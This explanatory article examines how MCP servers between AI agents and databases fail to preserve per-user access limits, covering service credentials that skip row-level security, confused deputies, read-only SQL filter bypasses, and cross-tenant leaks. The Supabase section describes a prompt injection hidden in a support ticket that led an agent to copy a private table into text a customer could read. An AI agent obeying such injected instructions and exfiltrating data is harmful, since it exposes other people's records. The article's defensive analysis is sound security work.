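# How agent integration layers lose the access boundaries their backends enforce

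## Access boundaries and the layer between an agent and its data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling other software. It may look up a record, use the result to decide what to do next, and sometimes change the record. The records sit in a database or business application, the *backend*, which has rules about who may read or change what. Agents commonly reach a backend through an *integration layer*, software that turns the agent's requests into requests the backend can process. A person's *access boundary* is the limit of what the backend allows that person to do. Some integration layers fail to preserve this boundary, so users can get rows, files or credentials through the agent that the backend would refuse to give them directly.

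The integration layer is most often a server that implements the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data. David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it as open source that November. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025.

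Use of MCP has grown very fast. In the project's anniversary post, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) counted more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026 of its development kits, which programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. A year earlier, the monthly figure was a little over 90 million. Of some 5 billion downloads since launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day. Counts of actual use are patchier but also suggest growth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) put MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, though the January figure is unpublished. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the company's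 own directory had over 950 servers, which millions of people used daily.

### Six invoices

The running example is an invented accounting service that keeps its customers' invoices in one six-row table in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system.

| Invoice | Company | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | 1,200 |
| 102 | B | 450 |
| 103 | A | 80 |
| 104 | B | 9,900 |
| 105 | A | 3,100 |
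| 106 | B | 640 |

Suppose Ana, who works for company A, connects to the database herself with her own login name and password. The database checks the password to establish who is making the request, which is *authentication*. *Authorization* is the further decision about whether that party may perform a particular action on a particular object. Ana is allowed to read invoice 101 but not invoice 102, though her password is correct in both cases. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) complain that people often confuse the two. The confusion does more harm with agents, because a service can be certain which agent sent a request and still have no grounds for thinking that the agent may perform that action for that person.

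A *principal* is a person, program or organisation whose authority a request can carry. Ana, company A, and a program with its own login that sends payment reminders every night are all principals. Surapani and colleagues sort the principals behind an agent's request into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the agent itself, any sub-agents, and the tool. A single request for invoices can therefore have several principals behind it, and the access it gets can depend on which of them the backend takes into account.

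In the example the backend takes Ana into account by means of a rule on the table:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_company ON invoices
  USING (company = (SELECT company FROM staff
                    WHERE login = current_user));
```

`current_user` is the database login under which the query runs. A second table, `staff`, lists each login's company. Once a table's owner has switched such rules on, the database tests every row against the policy and leaves out the rows that fail. This is *row-level security* (RLS), which PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* defines as restricting, user by user, which rows a query can return or a command can change. Ana asks for all invoices and gets 101, 103 and 105. Ben of company B sends the same query and gets the other three. Neither gets an error message about the rows left out.

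According to the PostgreSQL manual, the policies never apply to superusers or roles with a special bypass attribute, and they normally do not apply to the table's owner.

Companies A and B are *tenants*, separate customers who share one system, and keeping their data apart is *tenant isolation*. A service can do this with RLS, by giving each customer a separate database, or by having its own code add "where company is A" to every query it sends on Ana's behalf. Tenant isolation is coarser than a full set of access rules. If company A also stored its payroll with the service, Ana's manager might be allowed to read it when Ana was not. A system could keep A's data apart from B's and still show Ana her manager's salary.

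### The path of a request

Now suppose Ana puts her question to an agent instead: how much are we owed in total?

She types it into an AI application, such as Claude Desktop. *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the current Model Context Protocol specification, calls this application the *host*. The host runs the conversation with the language model and creates one or more *clients*, small components that each communicate with exactly one *server*. A server can run on Ana's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The accounting company runs a remote server for invoices, with the database behind it.

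Before the model can use the server it needs to have a description of what is on offer. The client therefore sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server answers with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The list need not be the same for everyone. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. In this case one tool, `list_invoices`, looks right to the model, and the host has the client call it. Shortened a little, the *tool call* looks like this:

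```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_invoices

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_invoices", "arguments": {}}}
```

The server turns the call into a database query, runs it, and returns the rows as the tool's result. The host passes them to the model, which adds up the amounts and writes Ana an answer. For a more complicated question, the model may repeat this process several times. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a request for help preparing a meeting leads to calls to a calendar, a chat service, a mailbox and a document store, each with its own access rules.

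The body of the message does not name Ana. A full request also carries metadata, omitted here, but the metadata describe the client software, its version and its capabilities. The server cannot learn who she is from the conversation, because the protocol's designers chose to keep the conversation in the host and pass each server only what it needs. The server also cannot rely on an earlier request to identify her. The version of the protocol that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July is *stateless*, which means that every request stands alone and any copy of the server may receive the next one. The server can therefore reliably establish facts about Ana only from the credential sent with the call.

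There are three such credentials on the way from Ana to her invoices, one for each step.

| Step | Typical credential | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the host | Her sign-in to the AI application | Who is using the application |
| Client to MCP server | An access token, or an API key | Who is calling the server, and with what permissions |
| MCP server to backend | A second token issued for the backend, or the server's own login | Whose rights the backend applies |

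The *access token* in the middle row is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. To get one, the client normally starts by sending a request without a token. The server refuses the request with status code 401 and directs the client to an *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens. Ana's browser opens, she signs in to the authorization server and approves the access, and the client receives a token, which it then attaches to every request. This procedure follows OAuth, the family of standards behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens.

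Many callers don't use OAuth. PostHog, an analytics company with its own MCP server, keeps a running tally of how agents sign in. Its *MCP leaderboard* has shown 83.9% using OAuth and 16.1% using a personal API key, a secret that the user copies into the agent's settings. Servers on the user's machine take their credentials from that machine's environment. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with the specification and still accept calls without a token.

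A token usually comes with limits. A *scope* is a named permission attached to the token, such as `invoices:read`. If Ana's token has only that scope and the agent calls a tool that issues refunds, the server should refuse with status code 403. A token's *audience* is the service for which the authorization server issued it. No other service should accept the token, so Ana's calendar server should reject her token for the invoice server.

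Neither limit applies to individual rows. The scope `invoices:read` lets Ana read invoices but doesn't specify which ones, and Ben's token has the same scope. A server can validate the token's signature, expiry date, audience and scope and still return invoices 102, 104 and 106 to Ana. To prevent this, some component has to map the token to company A and restrict the query to that company's invoices.

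This makes the last step the critical one. The server may not simply forward Ana's token to the database, a practice that the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids, so it needs a different credential there. It might obtain one that stands for Ana. Or it might use a *service credential*, a key or account that belongs to the layer itself. In the example that would be a database login called `invoice_server`, with a password in the server's configuration file and, very often, wider rights than any one user has, because it must work for all of them. The database then applies the rights of `invoice_server`, whoever typed the question. (Security researchers call a program that uses its own authority to do for a requester what the requester may not do a *confused deputy*.)

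### What it means to preserve a boundary

The example allows an exact definition. Let D(u) be the set of everything the backend lets user u do directly, and L(u) the set of everything u can do through the layer. The layer preserves u's boundary when

L(u) ⊆ D(u),

that is, when everything in L(u) is also in D(u). It has the property of *boundary preservation* when this holds for every user.

Each member of these sets is a pair of an action and an object. If Ana has only read access, D(Ana) consists of reading 101, reading 103 and reading 105. A layer that lets her read all six invoices fails because L(Ana) then contains three pairs that are not in D(Ana). A layer that lets her read only two of her three invoices passes. It may be broken in some other way, or someone may have narrowed it on purpose, but it gives Ana nothing that the backend would have refused her. A layer that lets her read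 the right three invoices and also change them fails, because "change 101" is a different pair from "read 101".

Counting rows is therefore a poor check. If the server mixed up its users and gave Ana the three invoices of company B, the count would be right but every row would be wrong. The comparison also has to be made separately for each user. If the server swapped Ana's and Ben's answers, the two of them combined would see nothing new, even though each would get the rows meant for the other.

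L(Ana) includes everything Ana *can* do, even if her agent never does it. For example, `list_invoices` might take a company name as an argument and return the invoices of whatever company the caller names. An agent that always fills in "A" will never show Ana a wrong row. The layer still fails, because a different argument would return company B's invoices, and a language model chooses the arguments. Calls don't have to come from a language model, either. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide for security testers, describes an MCP server as a web API open to any client that can send it requests.

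A tool that returns only a total can still cross the access boundary. A sum of 15,370 includes company B's invoices even though none of their rows appear, and Ana, who knows that her own invoices come to 4,380, can subtract to find the rest. The definition also has to apply at the time of each call. If Ana changed employer on Monday, D(Ana) shrank that day, and a layer that serves her a stored copy of the old answer on Tuesday gives her data outside D(Ana).

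For most people in Ana's position, "directly" would mean through the accounting service's web application rather than by logging in to a database. Some or all of the access rules may be in the application's code. In that case the application is the backend, and D(Ana) is what she could do after signing in to it. A server that bypasses the application and connects to the underlying database has to reproduce the rules in that code, or they won't be enforced.

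The definition requires less than one might want from a secure agent. It takes the backend's own rules as given, so if the accounting company wrote a bad policy that let Ana see all six rows, a layer that passes on all six still preserves the boundary. It also doesn't cover what Ana meant to delegate. Surapani and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which each action must fall within what the human delegated for the task. Ana may have wanted her agent to read invoice 101 and not the other two. An agent that reads all three stays inside D(Ana) but exceeds its instructions. That is a real problem, but it is harder to state precisely because it depends on what someone intended. Boundary preservation depends only on the backend's rules and the layer's behaviour, which anyone with a test account can compare.

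### Why the loss is silent

Suppose the invoice server returns all six rows. The agent then tells Ana that her company is owed 15,370, when the true figure is 4,380. She will notice the error if she knows the books well, but she may well miss it if she joined last week or asked which invoices are largest. The model has no independent record of how many invoices company A has, so six is as plausible as three.

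Returning too many rows doesn't raise an error either. The protocol reports faults in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, separately from problems the tool runs into, such as a failed connection or an impossible date, which it marks with an `isError` flag in the result. Here the query worked, so neither applies and the flag is false. A server can also publish a schema that clients can check results against, but the schema covers only form, and a list of six well-formed invoices is as valid as a list of three. A 403 refusal would appear only if some code had compared Ana's rights with the rows, and the fault is that no code did.

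The database's log is no more helpful if the server used its service credential. It shows a query from `invoice_server`, a login with permission to read the table. The entry is accurate and ordinary. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a similar problem with stolen tokens, where the thief's requests "appear legitimate to resource servers", but here the credential's owner is using it as intended.

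Human approval does little to help. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the client show the tool's inputs before sending them. Ana would see a request to list invoices, with no arguments, which is just what she asked for. The excess data is in the response, which no one can inspect until it has left the backend.

Users are also more likely to report missing data than extra data. If the layer returns two invoices instead of three, Ana misses one and writes to support, and a developer finds the filter that was too strict. If it returns six, Ana has everything she needs, and company B, whose invoices were exposed, does not see the exchange. Ordinary bug reports therefore tend to make a layer more permissive over time, and rarely make it stricter unless someone works out beforehand which rows Ana should get and compares them with the rows that arrive.

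## Row-level security when the layer uses its own credential

The policy on the invoice table looks up the company of `current_user`, the login on the database connection. If Ana connects herself, the value is `ana` and three rows pass. If the MCP server connects with its service credential, the value is `invoice_server` whether the question came from Ana, Ben or a script, so the same rows pass for all of them. Rewording the query doesn't get around the policy, because PostgreSQL tests every row against it before applying the query's own conditions (except for functions marked leakproof).

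Suppose `invoice_server` is an ordinary login with permission to read the tables. It belongs to no company, so it has no entry in `staff`. The lookup therefore finds nothing, and the comparison is neither true nor false. PostgreSQL returns only rows for which the comparison is true, so Ana's agent gets an empty list and tells her that nobody owes her company anything.

A developer will notice that within minutes and can quickly make the tool work in several ways. One is to add a second policy that lets `invoice_server` read every row. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row has to pass only one of them. Another is to give the login `BYPASSRLS`, the attribute that exempts a role from row policies. The server can also connect as a superuser or as the table's owner, whose login may already be in the configuration file because it created the tables.

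| Login on the connection | What PostgreSQL does with the policies | Rows Ana gets |
|---|---|---|
| `ana` | Tests each row against company A | 3 |
| `invoice_server`, ordinary login | Tests each row against no company | 0 |
| `invoice_server`, with a policy that allows it everything | Tests each row, and all six pass | 6 |
| `invoice_server` with `BYPASSRLS`, or a superuser | Skips them | 6 |
| The table's owner | Skips them by default | 6 |

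The `own_company` policy is unchanged in all of these cases. Row-level security is on, an auditor who lists the policies will find the correct one, and Ana still gets three rows if she logs in herself.

An owner can give up the exemption with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. In the example, the query then returns no rows instead of six, because the owner has no entry in `staff` either. The command has no effect on superusers or roles with `BYPASSRLS`. No setting on the table can produce the correct three rows, because the database receives nothing that identifies Ana or company A. The server has to supply that information with each request, which it can do in several ways.

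The exemptions exist for good reasons. The PostgreSQL manual gives the example of a backup, where a policy that silently left rows out could be disastrous. Owners can switch the policies off, so applying the policies to them by default would add little protection. A login that can read everything suits a backup job or a maintenance script because these act for the company that runs the database. The invoice server acts for Ana, but it may well have the same kind of login.

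Setup instructions for MCP servers often call for broad database logins. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,862 servers in two public collections, found 272 that work with SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. It classified the rights requested in each server's setup instructions, and the operations in its code, as reading, writing or administration. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher class than the code needed. The instructions for 47 servers called for root, a superuser or all privileges, but the code of 31 of those did no more than read and insert rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser for reading three metadata tables.

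These figures describe instructions, which an operator may ignore. They may also overstate the excess for servers that run whatever SQL the model writes, because the study could not count queries written only at run time. A broad grant doesn't always bypass row policies. In PostgreSQL, an account with "all privileges" on a table is still subject to the table's row policies, but a superuser login bypasses them for everyone who calls the server. Ma and colleagues distinguish the *database principal*, the account on the connection, from the *execution principal*, the server process that sends the query, and Ana is neither.

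### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave programs in the invoice server's position their standard name. It tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

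Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to do so. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and has no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

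Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability that let the compiler write to it.

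The tool `list_invoices` goes wrong in the same way as the compiler. It returns whatever the database returns, which is correct under Ana's own login but becomes wrong when the connection changes to `invoice_server`, even though the tool's code hasn't changed. Tymshare's user had to name the billing file, whereas Ana gets company B's invoices from a call with no arguments.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Write Priv(p) for the set of privileges that principal p holds, each of them a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user, a deputy and a privilege (o, r) such that

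1. (o, r) is not in Priv(user),
2. (o, r) is in Priv(deputy),
3. the user sends the deputy a request, and
4. as a consequence of the request, the deputy executes (o, r).

In this example, Ana is the user, the invoice server is the deputy, and the pair (o, r) is "read 102". Ana lacks this privilege, but `invoice_server` has it, and a tool call from Ana's client causes the server to read invoice 102. The same is true of invoices 104 and 106. Priv(Ana) equals D(Ana), and these three pairs are exactly the ones in L(Ana) but not in D(Ana).

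Taken literally, the four conditions are too broad. If the server adds a line to its own usage log whenever someone calls it, Ana's call makes it write to a table that she may not write to, and nobody would object. Gallo avoids this problem by asking what the user may *cause* rather than what the user may do personally. For example, a payment gateway's customer is entitled to cause a payment despite having no banking rights to move the money. Upkeep such as writing to the usage log counts as the deputy's own action. The conditions then cover only requests that pick out a target on which the requester had no right to cause the action. Ana's call still fails this test because nobody has authorised her to cause company B's invoices to be read on her behalf.

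Gallo also proves a small theorem that explains why the database can't sort this out alone. Describe each event by three things: the operation, the resource, and the *lineage*, meaning the chain of causes that led to it. Ben's request makes the server read invoice 102, and so does Ana's:

e₁ = (read, 102, Ben's request)
e₂ = (read, 102, Ana's request)

If a rule ignores the third entry and checks only whether the credential in use covers the operation, both events reduce to (read, 102), so the rule must allow both or refuse both. A rule that allows Ben's and refuses Ana's has to use something that differs between them, such as a user name or a token that stands for one of them. Although this result nearly restates the assumption, it shows that more policies, finer grants and `FORCE` all fail to separate Ana from Ben as long as they depend only on the rights of `invoice_server`.

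### The support ticket in Supabase

The best-known public case of a privileged layer over row-level security involves Supabase and is harder to classify than Ana's. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers. Code in a visitor's browser can access a database with a key that doesn't need to be secret, because row-level security limits what each visitor can see. Back-end code can use a second key, for a role named `service_role`, that bypasses row-level security.

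In July 2025 the AI security firm General Analysis published a post titled "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database". According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the firm set up a project with row-level security and connected Supabase's MCP server, in its default configuration, to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes three people in the scenario: a customer who files a support ticket, a support agent who handles tickets under a role that can't read a private table, and a developer who uses Cursor, which reaches the database with the rights of `service_role`.

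The ticket contained text addressed to an AI model, a technique called *prompt injection*. When the developer had the agent read the tickets, the model treated the text as instructions. It read the private table and wrote what it found into the ticket, where the customer could see it. This was a demonstration on a test project, though the survey calls it an "incident".

A month before, the programmer Simon Willison had given the name "lethal trifecta" to the general pattern, in which an agent has access to private data, takes in content from unvetted people, and has a way to send data out. General Analysis's project had all three inside a single database. The agent needed no email account or web access, because it could send data out through a row that the customer could read. Supabase credits Willison with raising the issue first, but its post restates the trifecta "in technical terms" as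 a language model, automatic tool calls and private data. This version is less helpful than Willison's to an operator looking for ingredients to remove, because it describes nearly every useful agent.

Supabase replied in September, and much of the reply is right. It argues that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which stayed fully enforced. The server ran under a role with higher privileges, and PostgreSQL gave that role its documented access. A ten-line script with the same key would have read the same table. The weakness is also not specific to MCP or Supabase. When a language model reads text from strangers and can also fetch data and act, somebody may be able to steer it through that text. Supabase lists documented problems with GitHub's MCP server, Claude Desktop and a WhatsApp server. No Supabase customer had reported a leak by this route. Supabase did not host the server at that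 time. It had published the code for developers to run themselves while prototyping, without real customer data.

Supabase also concedes that its defenses "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It had wrapped query results in warnings to the model, tested these on weaker models that fall for injections more easily, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. Contrary to the intended use, many people who build software with AI have no separate test system and "are developing on production databases". Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. For those who run the model themselves, it suggests CaMeL, a design that separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that controls the actions.

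No leaks have been reported, so it is fair to call the case a demonstration. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about how often such leaks happen, because the database log would show permitted queries from a permitted role, and the customer who gained the data has no reason to report it.

### Whose boundary was lost?

The layer preserved the developer's access boundary, because the developer could read every row directly. If the support agent had opened the ticket through the same server, the case would have been as clear as Ana's, because the support agent's role could not read the private table and the server could. The customer's case is harder to judge. The customer could read the ticket and its replies directly, but got rows from a private table through the agent.

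Whether the layer lost the customer's boundary depends on what counts as acting through it, since L(u) contains everything that u can do through the layer. The customer never called the MCP server and held no token for it, but influenced its tool calls by filing a ticket that a developer had the agent read. It seems right to count this as acting through the layer, because text that reaches the model influences the tool calls much as an argument would, except that the model may ignore it.

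That exception makes testing harder, though. A single call shows whether Ana gets six rows, because that depends on the configuration. Whether the customer gets private rows depends on the model, the wording, and how carefully the developer reads each tool call before approving it, so ten failed attempts don't show that the next one will fail.

Formal definitions disagree on whether the ticket case is a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy as a case where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the authenticated user who began the task is not. Ana's six rows fit this definition, but the ticket doesn't, because the developer who began the task had access to everything. Under the paper's definitions, the ticket is an indirect prompt injection, which requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated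 source and an action that fails to serve the user's task. The ticket also violates what the paper calls data isolation, because private data went to someone with no permission to receive it.

Gallo's four conditions fit if we treat the ticket as the request and the customer as the user. But Gallo analyses a similar example, an agent asked to summarise a document containing hidden instructions, differently. On that analysis, a person who sets a task delegates a chosen part of their authority, and the agent may use only that part. A developer who asks about the tickets has delegated the right to read tickets, but not the right to read the private table, even though the developer could open that table by hand. This gives the verdict most people would want, but it requires someone to specify what each task needs, as does Surapani and colleagues' stricter standard for delegation. A connection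 with the rights of `service_role` includes no such specification.

### "Bypassed" or "enforced for the wrong principal"

Supabase objects to the word *bypass*, but its own documentation uses it. Supabase's *Securing your data* tells developers never to expose secret and service role keys because "they bypass RLS", and an older page, Supabase's *Understanding API Keys*, says the same of `service_role`. PostgreSQL calls the attribute `BYPASSRLS`. The role therefore bypasses row-level security, and the server ran with the role's rights. Supabase can fairly deny that MCP broke anything to get around row-level security, since the role was already exempt before anyone connected an agent.

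In every six-row case, the database applied its own rules correctly, but to the wrong principal. "Enforced for the wrong principal" comes closer to describing this, and it fits the third line of the table above, where PostgreSQL tests all six invoices against a policy for `invoice_server` and they pass. It doesn't fit an exempt role, because PostgreSQL then skips the row policies, as its rules require.

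Ana's case is clearly better described as the database checking access for the wrong principal than as someone bypassing a control, because the description affects how people try to fix the problem. If they think the principal is wrong, they will look at the connection and either use a different login or find a way to pass Ana's identity to the database. If they think someone bypassed a control, they will naturally look for a flaw in it and install a patch, tighten the policies or wait for a new version, none of which would stop Ana from seeing company B's invoices.

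This repair is at best half right for the ticket, because no principal is obviously the right one to run the query as. The developer asked the question, but the query returns the same rows under the developer's own login. Running it with the customer's rights would be safe and still let the agent read that one ticket. But a developer who wants a summary of fifty open tickets is reading text by perhaps fifty customers, and no single login represents them all. Here the repair has to remove one of Willison's three ingredients. Supabase's advice to keep agents away from production data removes the private data. The warnings and classifiers the company tried earlier removed none of the three and, by its own account, only reduced the risk.

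Supabase has since changed the product in ways that fit both readings. It now hosts the server itself. According to its current documentation, the server works with the developer's permissions, and developers should not give it to their customers. A separate server for an application's own users goes through the application's REST interface. In its 2025 reply, Supabase had described a planned server of this kind as a way to use a project's existing permissions and row policies. The project page also recommends read-only mode by default. That mode would have stopped General Analysis's demonstration as staged, because the agent had to write the private rows into the ticket. The agent could still have read the rows, though, and passed them on if it had another outlet, such as a web request.

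### A server with no authentication

Ana and the developer had signed in, but mcp-pinot, a server that connects agents to the analytics database Apache Pinot, did not require this by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) records that versions up to 3.0.1 started by default with authentication off and accepted connections on every network interface. Anyone who could reach the machine over the network could call every tool, including those that run SQL and change table definitions. The server ran these calls with its own Pinot credentials, so the caller had full read and write access to whatever those credentials covered. GitLab's entry calls this a confused deputy, gives it the maximum severity score of 10, and lists version 3.1.0 as the fix.

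For a stranger, D(u) is empty, at least where Pinot itself requires a login, so every successful call crosses the boundary. Turning on authentication keeps strangers out, but it doesn't change whose rights Pinot applies for legitimate users. If every call still runs under the server's own credentials, two authenticated users with different rights in Pinot will get the same access through the server, just as Ana and Ben do.

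### Read-only filters and the account behind them

Many database servers for agents connect through a powerful account supplied by the operator but are meant to use only some of its privileges, usually read access. The server tries to enforce this limit by inspecting each SQL statement, or wrapping it in some protection, before sending it to the database. This is convenient because nobody has to create a new database account, but it is also fragile, as a series of advisories in 2025 and 2026 showed.

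SQL is a large language, and a filter has to work out from a statement's text what the database will do. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), Amazon's open-source MCP server for PostgreSQL checked statements against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so some statements could change data in what was supposed to be read-only use. In Amazon's server for MySQL, comments inside a statement could make the read-only check miss something it should have blocked, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026).

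A list of permitted functions is safer in principle than a list of forbidden inputs, because anything the author forgets stays blocked. Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, used such a list of permitted functions in its restricted mode. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* explains that the code checked functions against the list only in some parts of a query, so a forbidden function in the FROM clause passed unchecked. A caller could use this to read files on the database server's machine.

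Leaving enforcement to the database does not always help either. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several statements in one call, so a caller could end the transaction and run more statements outside its read-only restriction.

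In all four servers, the permissions of the database account used for the connection set the real limit. A caller can run any statement that both the filter and the account allow. An operator who trusts the filter has little reason to restrict the account, but if the filter has a gap, only the account's permissions can stop the extra statements it lets through. AWS describes its MySQL server's read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and says "the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user".

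Another flaw in Amazon's PostgreSQL server shows how much can depend on the privileges of the layer's credential. AWS (2026) reports that, in installations the customer manages, a failure of the read-only check could let an attacker run operating system commands on the machine that hosts the database. PostgreSQL doesn't let ordinary logins run such commands or read files on the server, so the same gaps would have exposed far less if the layer had used an ordinary login.

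AWS fixed both PostgreSQL flaws in version 1.1.7 and the MySQL one in 1.0.23. For PostgreSQL, it also advises operators to create a dedicated role with only the privileges the agent needs, and never to connect as a superuser or the cluster's master user, partly because those logins skip row-level security. Postgres MCP Pro had no fix for months. Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (2026) dates the first report to 6 June, and OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) dates publication to 4 September. At the start of December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version and no evidence of exploitation. For operators who keep using the server in the meantime, Callahan recommends giving it a role without the right to read server files.

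Anthropic released the reference server in November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the package that people install never got the fix. In August it still had 21,000 downloads a week.

Supabase's read-only mode instead runs queries as a separate PostgreSQL user with only read rights, which makes G smaller without having to interpret the SQL. Ma and colleagues call a separate account with minimal rights a strong baseline, though one that requires coordinating identities and policies across the server, the deployment and the database. Their own tool, MAP, is for operators who keep the broad credential. It runs in the host's operating system, outside the MCP server. It assigns each server process a maximum access level (read, write or administration) and blocks any query above that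 level before it reaches the database. On 123 working servers and in a set of controlled tests, MAP enforced these limits without disrupting normal use. It added an average of 28 microseconds per query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. MAP is still a filter, because it has to classify SQL, but a compromised server can't switch it off. The design assumes that the server and the database share a machine.

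None of this ensures that Ana gets the right rows. Fetching six invoices is a read, so even a flawless read-only filter allows it. A read-only account also allows it if a policy lets that account read every row. Amazon's PostgreSQL flaws resemble the Supabase ticket in one respect: the person who gains is often not the person who signed in. AWS describes an attacker with no account who places SQL in content that an authenticated user later submits to the agent. If that user could already write to the database, a broken read-only mode gave them nothing new, but it let the attacker's SQL write to the database too.

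Even with a minimal account, users of the same server can still interfere with one another. The reference server reused a pool of open database connections across calls. Datadog found that one caller could change a connection's settings and the next caller would inherit the change. A caller could, for instance, set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed. Datadog's patch therefore accepts only one statement per call and discards the connection afterwards.

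## Mixing up users and tenants inside a shared server

A pooled connection can pass one caller's settings on to the next. A shared server can also pass on a caller's credential, so the next caller's request succeeds with the previous caller's rights.

Suppose the accounting company's MCP server stops using `invoice_server` and instead logs in to the database separately for each user. Ana's query runs as `ana`, Ben's runs as `ben`, and each gets three invoices. Then the server picks the wrong login and runs Ana's query as `ben`. PostgreSQL tests every row against company B and returns invoices 102, 104 and 106. Ana's agent tells her that her company is owed 10,990 instead of 4,380.

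The server attached Ben's credential to Ana's request. The database applied `ben`'s permissions correctly, and trimming that login's privileges would not help, because Ben needs all of them. The server could also have made a mistake earlier, by identifying Ana as Ben when her request came in, or later, by running both queries correctly and sending Ana's answer to Ben. In that last case, even the database log is correct, because `ana` did read invoices 101, 103 and 105.

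### Asana, May and June 2025

The best-known case, at Asana, has the least published detail. Asana sells software for planning and tracking work, and on 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server that let customers use their Asana data in AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. Asana took the server offline to investigate and then fixed the code, according to a timeline by the security company UpGuard (2025). The bug had apparently been there since the launch.

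Asana wrote to customers on 16 June. Until that day, its status page had described the shutdown only as maintenance, as the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) shows. Asana expected to restore the server on 17 June and later reported that it was working again. Customers had to reconnect manually so that each could decide when to do it.

Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. This may overstate how many organisations had data exposed, because Asana notified every customer with anyone who had used the server. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists the data at risk as task details, project metadata, team information, comments and discussions, and uploaded files. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server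 and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which they could do only if they recognised the data as someone else's.

Asana also said that the exposure stayed within the MCP user's permissions. This presumably means the user whose data leaked, since a person at company A normally has no permissions at company B. A file that no MCP user at company B could open would therefore not have been at risk.

Asana called the fault a "bug" and a "vulnerability" in the notices that UpGuard quotes. The more specific term "logic flaw" in news coverage came from UpGuard through the news site BleepingComputer, according to Creative Collaboration's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). Asana has not publicly explained how the fault worked, but it promised a formal post-mortem to customers who asked for one.

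### Session identifiers and proof of identity

Several of the flaws with a published cause involve *sessions*, which are series of requests that a server treats as belonging together. Under the version of MCP before July 2026, a client first sent an `initialize` request. The server could reply with a session identifier, typically a long random string, which the client then repeated in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of later requests. If the server used OAuth tokens or API keys, the client also sent one of those with every request, in a different header.

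Each of Ana's requests therefore carried two values that seemed to identify her, but only the token was evidence of who had sent the request. The session identifier just indicated which series the request belonged to. In the same way, a hotel guest who charges a drink to room 412 tells the bar staff which bill to use without showing that the room is theirs.

A session didn't reliably correspond to a conversation either. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that led to the removal of sessions, describes how differently the main clients used them. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A subagent might share its parent's session or get its own.

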